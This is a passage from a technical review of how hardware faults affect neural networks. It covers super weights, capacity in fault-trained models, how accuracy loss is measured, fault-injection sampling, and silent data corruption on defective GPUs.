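One possible reason for this fragility is that some models depend on a handful of weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero. Its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. They call weights with this effect super weights and found at most six per model. Setting 7,000 other unusually large weights to zero lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

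All of the super weights are in the down-projection (Down), usually in one of the first few blocks. The super weight multiplies an activation that is already large, and the residual path carries the huge result through the rest of the network. Without the super weight, Llama-7B gives "the" about twice its usual probability and a comma about ten times its usual probability. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the huge activation, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight also affects the model in other ways.

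Dropping blocks removes super weights far more often than bit flips change them. At a bit error rate of 10^−9, a flip changes one particular 16-bit weight about once in 60 million runs. At a drop probability p of 0.01, the block containing that weight drops out in one sequence in a hundred. Phi-3-mini has six super weights in six separate blocks, so about 6% of sequences would lose at least one. At a p of 0.05, 26% would.

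Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test by zeroing weights at the published positions in five models, and all five collapsed. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to 47,951. Zeroing the two largest down-projection weights in each of five other models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B, had no effect. This may only mean that size is a poor way to find super weights, because Yu and colleagues found theirs from spikes in the activations.

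McCourt and colleagues suggest that longer training makes ordinary models more fragile because it gives them more super weights or similar outliers. They cite *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* by Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), which tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median one during the training of nine models but did not count outliers. In the middle layers the ratio kept rising until training ended, while in the first and last few layers it peaked early and then declined. By the end of training, the ratio was 83 in a model with 14 million weights and 3,200 in one with 12 billion.

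Growing outliers could still explain why faults do more harm after longer training. But the model in the fault tests has only 50 million weights, and outliers are mildest in small models. Nobody has checked whether this model collapses because the faults affect its outliers.

### Effective capacity

Training with the faults removes most of this fragility. In McCourt and colleagues' tests, models trained at a given fault rate kept a steady temperature and nearly all their capacity at inference fault rates up to that level, regardless of how long they were trained. They began to degrade at higher rates.

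Such a model still predicts text less well than an ordinary model of the same size on correct hardware. The paper measures this gap as effective capacity, η/N, where N is the number of weights in the fault-trained model and η is the number in an ordinary model with the same loss. A fault-trained model with a billion weights that does as well as an ordinary one with 600 million has an effective capacity of 0.6.

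The ratio also gives a rough break-even point for energy. At a capacity of 0.6, the faulty chip has to run a model 1.67 times as large, so it saves energy only if each operation takes less than 60% of the usual energy. McCourt and colleagues simulated their faults on ordinary GPUs and did not measure energy savings.

### Why capacity falls and then recovers

For ordinary models, the loss above some floor falls as a power of the number of weights N and of the number of training tokens D. The fault-trained models needed one more term:

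L = E + e^(α₀ − α₁n − α₂n²) + e^(β₀ − β₁d)

Here n = ln(N/40 million), d = ln(D/40 million), and E is the floor that more size or data cannot remove. McCourt and colleagues fitted the other coefficients separately for each fault rate. Without faults, α₂ is zero, which gives the usual power law.

With unlimited training data the last term disappears. If the floor E is the same with and without faults, setting the two size terms equal and solving for η gives

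ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²

- c₀ = (α₀(p) − α₀(0)) / α₁(0)
- c₁ = 1 − α₁(p)/α₁(0)
- c₂ = α₂(p)/α₁(0)

Faults lower α₁ and raise α₂. A small fault-trained model therefore gains less from extra weights than an ordinary one, and capacity falls. The α₂ term makes each further increase in size help more, so beyond n = c₁/(2c₂) the fault-trained model gains faster than the ordinary one and capacity recovers.

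The table uses invented coefficients to show the shape: α₁(0) = 0.30, α₁(p) = 0.25, α₂(p) = 0.02 and a difference of 0.18 in α₀.

| Weights in the fault-trained model | Equivalent ordinary model | Effective capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 6.8 million | 0.85 |
| 40 million | 22 million | 0.55 |
| 140 million | 69 million | 0.49 |
| 1 billion | 640 million | 0.64 |
| 3.6 billion | 3.6 billion | 1.00 |

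The real models had up to 930 million weights, and the recovery does not depend on the exact formula. The usual law without α₂ fitted the fault-trained models badly, and the measured losses show the bend once the fitted data term is subtracted.

That subtraction matters most for the largest models. The ten smaller sizes were trained on up to 320 tokens per weight, but the six sizes above 110 million weights were trained on at most 20, because more would have cost too much. The estimate of their capacity with unlimited data is therefore an extrapolation that relies heavily on how the smaller models responded to more text.

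### The cost in training data

Fault-trained models also need more text. Let δ be the number of tokens that brings the data term of an ordinary model down to the same value. Then

ln(D/δ) = (β₀(p) − β₀(0))/β₁(0) + (1 − β₁(p)/β₁(0)) d

Because β₁ falls as the fault rate rises, the multiple D/δ grows with both the fault rate and the size of the training run. If faults lowered β₁ by 10%, for example, every tenfold increase in training text would raise the multiple by 26%. No single figure for the extra data therefore applies to all models. A developer has to weigh the longer training against the energy saved in later use.

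### The conjecture about larger models

The largest network measured has just under a billion weights. McCourt and colleagues conjecture that, for fault rates below some threshold, capacity stays above a fixed positive value at any network size.

Their argument comes from coding theory. The simplest protection against errors is to keep several copies of each value. If models did this, they argue, the useful share of the weights would fall steadily towards zero as models grew. A "good" code spreads information so that the redundancy stays a fixed fraction of the whole. The recovery in capacity looks more like a good code than like copying. Their only evidence is the shape of the curve, and they leave the search for such codes in the trained weights to future work.

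The fitted curve has to flatten or turn down somewhere beyond the range of the experiments. In the example above, capacity reaches 1 at 3.6 billion weights and would then keep rising, but dropping products at random should not make a model better than an ordinary one of the same size with unlimited data.

What happens there depends on whether faults raise the floor E. If they do, even an infinitely large fault-trained model only matches some ordinary model of fixed size, so η stops growing and η/N falls towards zero. A small rise matters, because it multiplies capacity by

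(1 + Δ/L_N)^(−1/α₁(0))

where Δ is the rise in the floor and L_N the size term of the loss. With an α₁(0) of 0.3, a rise of a tenth of L_N cuts capacity by 27%, and a rise equal to L_N cuts it by 90%. Even in the largest models, L_N was still about half as large as E, too large to pin the floor down, so McCourt and colleagues set E to the same value for every fault rate.

An earlier theorem partly supports the conjecture. In *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved that a network of unreliable neurons can carry out any logical calculation with an arbitrarily small chance of error if the noise is below a threshold. Their construction uses a code modelled on the brain's grid cells, which record an animal's position as remainders, much as the chip does with its sums. But it needs on the order of N log(N/ε) neurons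 for N logic gates and an error probability of ε, so the number of gates per neuron still falls slowly as the network grows. The conjecture is stronger, and it concerns networks produced by ordinary training instead of a hand-built design.

Extending the experiments to about 100 billion weights would take around 100 million GPU-hours, roughly 2,500 times as many as the original experiments used. A first step that needs less compute would be to train on simple artificial data for which the lowest possible loss is known and small models already come close to it.

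### Dropped blocks and raw wrong numbers

All these results apply to chips that catch their errors. Dropping a block, like skipping products in ThUnderVolt, usually does much less harm than using a wrong sum, but it can do more harm when only a low bit is wrong. In the remainder example, dropping the block removes 137 from the sum, while the flipped bit would have added 64. McCourt and colleagues did not test whether fault-trained models also tolerate uncaught errors.

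Ordinary models sometimes fail badly under raw errors. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M at a rate of 3 × 10^−4, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. Perplexity stayed near normal in most of the 500 trials but rose above 100 in 26. In some of those 26, a single flipped bit caused the failure, and flipping that bit alone reproduced it.

Larger ordinary models also seem to tolerate raw flips better, though the advantage is smaller than it first appears. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) reports that 5,000 flips left a 1.5-billion-weight model with 4.8% accuracy and a 70-billion-weight model with 58.4%. But the larger model had 47 times as many weights, and so far fewer flips per weight. A 7-billion-weight model with 500 flips, the same number per weight as the 70-billion-weight model, scored 40.7%. Part of the gap between these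 two models may exist even without faults, since larger models usually score higher.

The remainder check also covers only the sums. In Chai and colleagues' GPU experiments, most of the failures were crashes, many of them from corrupted memory addresses, and training cannot make a model tolerate a crash. A chip of this kind would have to run its control circuits at a safe voltage or protect them in some other way.

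## Measuring accuracy loss across model families

A two-point drop in accuracy from hardware faults can mean different amounts of damage in an image classifier, a graph network and a language model. The size of the drop depends on what counts as a correct output, how accurate the model was without faults, and how many faults it received.

### What each measure counts

Most image studies use top-1 accuracy, the share of images where the correct class gets the highest score. Graph studies use the share of nodes classified correctly. A graph network classifies all its nodes in one run, so misclassifying one more document in the Cora dataset lowers accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. However, a study that counts every run in which any node's predicted class changes would record that run as a failure.

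Language models have no standard measure of accuracy loss. Xie and colleagues alone used three measures. They used accuracy for predicting the last word of a text and solving maths problems, perplexity for Wikipedia text, and ROUGE-1, which scores the words a text shares with a reference text, for news summaries. Studies of programming tasks usually count the generated programs that pass a set of tests. Chai and colleagues used the strictest measure, which counts any changed token as a failure.

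Suppose a maths problem has the answer 32, and the fault-free model writes "32 eggs are left". The table gives scores for two possible outputs after a fault, using the fault-free text as the ROUGE-1 reference.

| Measure | "There are 32 eggs left" | "42 eggs are left" |
|---|---|---|
| Any changed token | failure | failure |
| Exact match of the number | correct | wrong |
| ROUGE-1 (1 is best) | 0.89 | 0.75 |

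The first fault counts as harmless under exact match but as a failure when measured by changed tokens. The wrong number lowers the ROUGE-1 score only slightly more than the new wording does.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If a fault cuts one token's probability from 0.5 to 10^−10 in a text of 1,000 tokens, perplexity rises by only 2.3%, though in a written answer that token might be the deciding number. The text is also fixed in advance, so the model never has to continue from its own wrong token. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with simulated GPU defects, and some models with nearly normal perplexity still did worse on two tests of language understanding.

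A fault can also damage a model's predictions without changing its accuracy. If a fault lowers the probability p of the right option in a multiple-choice question from 0.70 to 0.45 and no other option exceeds 0.30, the answer stays correct, but the loss, −ln p, rises from 0.36 to 0.80. *BitFlipScope* (2025), on locating bit flips in language models, uses both accuracy and loss for this reason.

A fault can change many of a model's predictions while barely changing its accuracy. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on defective machines from a cloud provider. After training on one defective machine, the model got 36.78% of a set of maths questions right, compared with 37.22% after the same training on a healthy machine, but 42% of its answers were different. Shuffling the training data differently on a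 healthy machine changed 57% of the answers, so counts of changed predictions need a baseline for ordinary variation. These counts also treat corrections as failures. Bires and colleagues, for example, count any change in the top class as a failure, even if the new class is the right one.

### Weak baselines

A model that mostly guesses has little accuracy to lose. If a fault turns a share f of a model's answers into random guesses, accuracy falls by

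f × (A − c)

where A is the fault-free accuracy and c the accuracy of guessing. The table assumes that a tenth of the answers become guesses.

| Model and task | Fault-free accuracy | Guessing | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76% | 0.1% | 7.6 |
| GCN, Cora (7 categories) | 81% | 14% | 6.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, BoolQ (yes or no) | 84% | 50% | 3.4 |
| A weak model, four options | 30% | 25% | 0.5 |

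The damage is the same in every row, but in the last row the noise in most experiments would hide it. Huang and colleagues warn that noise dominates the results when the fault-free model is weak.

*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) gives the example of an earlier study that ranked skills by how much models forgot them during further training. After a correction for guessing, the largest loss was in domain knowledge, where the models' accuracy had started near chance.

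Some studies report a relative drop instead. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) uses

1 − (accuracy with the flip) / (accuracy without it)

and rounds the weights to int8 in the same way for both runs, so that rounding doesn't count as damage. A relative drop makes strong and weak models easier to compare but doesn't correct for guessing. If a model falls from 84% to 50% on yes/no questions, it has lost all its ability on the task, but the relative drop is only 40%.

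### Errors per prediction or answer

Fault studies define error rates differently. Some give the chance that each stored bit flips, some give the chance that each operation goes wrong, and others inject exactly one fault into each run. The table gives the expected number of errors at two rates, one flip per billion bits of stored weights and one wrong result per trillion multiply-adds. The language model's figures are for a 500-token prompt and a 200-token output.

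| | GCN on Cora, one run | ResNet-50, one image | 7-billion-weight model, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 23,000 | 26 million | 7 billion |
| Bits per weight | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| Flipped weight bits at 10^−9 | 0.0007 | 0.8 | 112 |
| Multiply-adds | 63 million | 4 billion | 4.9 trillion |
| Wrong operations at 10^−12 | 0.00006 | 0.004 | 4.9 |

The Cora graph network classifies 2,708 documents in one run, so each prediction takes only about 23,000 multiply-adds, including multiplications by zero. Wang and colleagues found a cutoff rate of about 10^−6 for most graph networks. At that rate, the Cora network's weights would have less than one bit flip on average, compared with 112,000 in the language model's weights.

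A flipped weight also causes many more wrong results than a faulty operation does. The language model uses each weight about 700 times per answer, ResNet-50 about 150 times per image on average, and the graph network once per document. One flip therefore causes hundreds or thousands of wrong products.

Results from experiments with one fault per run need a further step. If a single fault ruins an answer with probability v, and an answer receives λ faults on average, the share of ruined answers is about

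1 − e^(−λv)

provided the faults act independently. Suppose v is 1% for both ResNet-50 and the language model, so that they look equally robust in a one-fault experiment. At one wrong operation per trillion, the language model gets 4.8% of its answers wrong because of faults and ResNet-50 gets 0.004% of its images wrong.

Running time is a better basis than the number of operations for estimating how often particle strikes cause errors. If a GPU produces one wrong result per 1,000 hours and an answer takes ten seconds, about one answer in 360,000 contains an error.

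### How many runs an experiment needs

Testing every possible fault is practical only for small networks. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) did this for the 268,346 weights of ResNet-20. Each weight has 32 bits and each bit can stick at 0 or 1, which makes 17,174,144 faults. The test took about 37 days.

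Most researchers test a random sample, following a method from *Statistical Fault Injection*, a 2009 paper by Leveugle and colleagues. The sample size is

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

- N is the number of possible faults.
- e is the margin of error.
- p is the expected failure rate.
- t is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%.

Because p is unknown in advance, the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, the formula gives about 9,600 runs for both ResNet-20 and the language model, which has 112 billion weight bits. At 99% confidence, ResNet-20 needs 16,625 runs. The size of the model hardly matters once N is large, but narrowing the margin to 0.1 points raises the number of runs to about 960,000.

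A margin of one point is also too wide when the failure rate is itself around 1%. The standard error of a measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

so if 500 runs show a failure rate of 1%, the standard error is about 0.44 points. That rate rests on five failures, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. Chai and colleagues did 500 runs for each bit position, which is plenty to establish the peak at bit 30 but too few to rank the positions with rates near 1%. Telling a rate of 1% from one of 2% reliably takes about 2,300 runs for each.

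An overall sample also gives little information about individual layers. Of the 16,625 faults in the ResNet-20 sample, only 27 are in the first layer. Ruospo and colleagues compared several sampling plans with their full test. Sampling each layer separately took 307,650 runs and cut the average margin per layer from 1.57 points to 0.19. Sampling each bit position in each layer, with fewer runs for bits that barely change a weight, took 207,837 runs and cut the margin to 0.08.

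The formula assumes independent runs, which is doubtful when a study runs each question ten times, as Huang and colleagues did. If faults easily change the answer to a question, several of its ten runs will tend to fail. With a correlation of 0.3 between runs on the same question, 10,000 runs give about as much information as 2,700 independent ones.

### Errors on defective machines

With good sampling, a study can precisely measure the effects of the faults it injects, but not whether real hardware produces such faults. The best evidence on that comes from machines that failed in data centres.

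In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the defects, and 40% appeared after around a year. When the researchers reran the work that had exposed the faults, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others only about once in 100 million runs.

The errors depended on the circuit, the number format and the input values. One GPU's errors were below 0.001, while another's were on the order of 10,000. The first GPU made errors in matrix products only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. This dependence on inputs is why standard stress tests, which run artificial workloads, missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

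Matrix multiplication was the first operation to go wrong on only four of the 23 GPUs (about 17%). All four still multiplied correctly in float16 and bfloat16, the usual formats for language models, and failed in float32, float64 or int8. Four GPUs are too few to show that these two formats are safer. Even if half of all such GPUs failed in float16 or bfloat16, a sample of four would include none of them about 6% of the time.

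Ma and colleagues compared the output of each part of a transformer on 15 defective machines with its output on a healthy machine. Nine of the 15 produced wrong attention outputs in the forward pass, the part of training that resembles inference. Among these nine, the share of attention outputs that were wrong ranged from about one in 15 billion to 2.9%.

In a model with 32 blocks and 4,096 features per token, a 700-token answer involves about 92 million attention outputs. The mildest machine would therefore corrupt one answer in about 170, and the worst would corrupt more than 100 features of every token in every block. An experiment that injects one flip per answer produces far more errors than the mildest machine would and far fewer than the worst. Real errors also came in bursts separated by long quiet periods.

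Many wrong values were far from correct. In the worst step on one machine, the wrong attention outputs were off by an average of 1,120 times their correct values, though this ratio can be very large when the correct value is close to zero.

Rounding may not be the only reason why checksums failed on 14 of these 15 machines. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) suggests that the faults lay outside the matrix multiplication circuits. The ByteDance results make this plausible, since most of those GPUs first went wrong in other operations, such as routing tokens to experts. One such error corrupted a token count and crashed the program, much as flipped addresses did in Chai and colleagues' experiments.

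Circuit simulation shows how a defect appears in a matrix. Tyagi and colleagues used the circuit description of NVIDIA's H100 GPU to replay calculations from a training run. They recorded more than 6,000 error patterns and describe three of them.

- A fault in a matrix multiplication circuit corrupted patches of 3 × 3 numbers, always at the same bit.
- A fault in an ordinary arithmetic unit left most results correct but occasionally produced a very wrong one.
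- A fault in a cache corrupted a whole row.

Independent random flips reproduce none of these patterns well. The third pattern is especially serious for a language model if the row holds one token's features, because the other features then can't compensate.

### What carries over from training to inference

These studies all concern training, but a defective circuit also multiplies wrongly during inference. The shapes of the errors, their recurrence on the same machine and their dependence on input values should therefore be similar in inference, but their effect on the model may differ.

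Training can absorb some errors because averaging weight updates across many GPUs dilutes the effect of one faulty GPU, and common training software skips an update if the loss becomes NaN. Inference has neither protection. But a brief error during training can cause a lasting change in the weights, whereas at inference the weights stay correct unless the fault is in the memory that holds them.

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in matrix instructions while training a 60-million-weight model. Flips in the forward pass could produce NaN or enormous attention scores, but almost all the measurable increases in the final loss came from faults in the backward pass, which computes the weight updates. Forward-pass faults could still matter at inference, because the user would receive the corrupted output, which the finished model's loss doesn't measure. The researchers describe their fault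 rates as a stress test, higher than those in real training.

A model's accuracy is an equally poor guide to whether the machine that trained it does arithmetic correctly. The machine that computed 2.9% of attention outputs incorrectly produced a model that scored 87.10% on a set of science questions, while the healthy machine's model scored 83.80%.

The ranking of number formats by resilience depends on whether crashes are counted. In Tyagi and colleagues' runs with the smaller of two GPT-2 models, 16.7% of the float16 runs crashed and 11.0% finished with perplexity more than 1% away from normal. With FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, 41.9% crashed and 0.5% finished with changed perplexity. Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because its completed runs differ least from normal, but it would rank last by the share of runs that finished normally.

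An average over random faults also doesn't show how unevenly real defects affect a deployed model's users. If one GPU in 1,000 ruins a tenth of its answers, the average loss is 0.01%, too small for most accuracy tests to detect, but users whose requests go to that GPU get one bad answer in ten. Testing each GPU separately on the model's real workload would find the defective one more reliably, provided its errors occur often enough to show up during the test.
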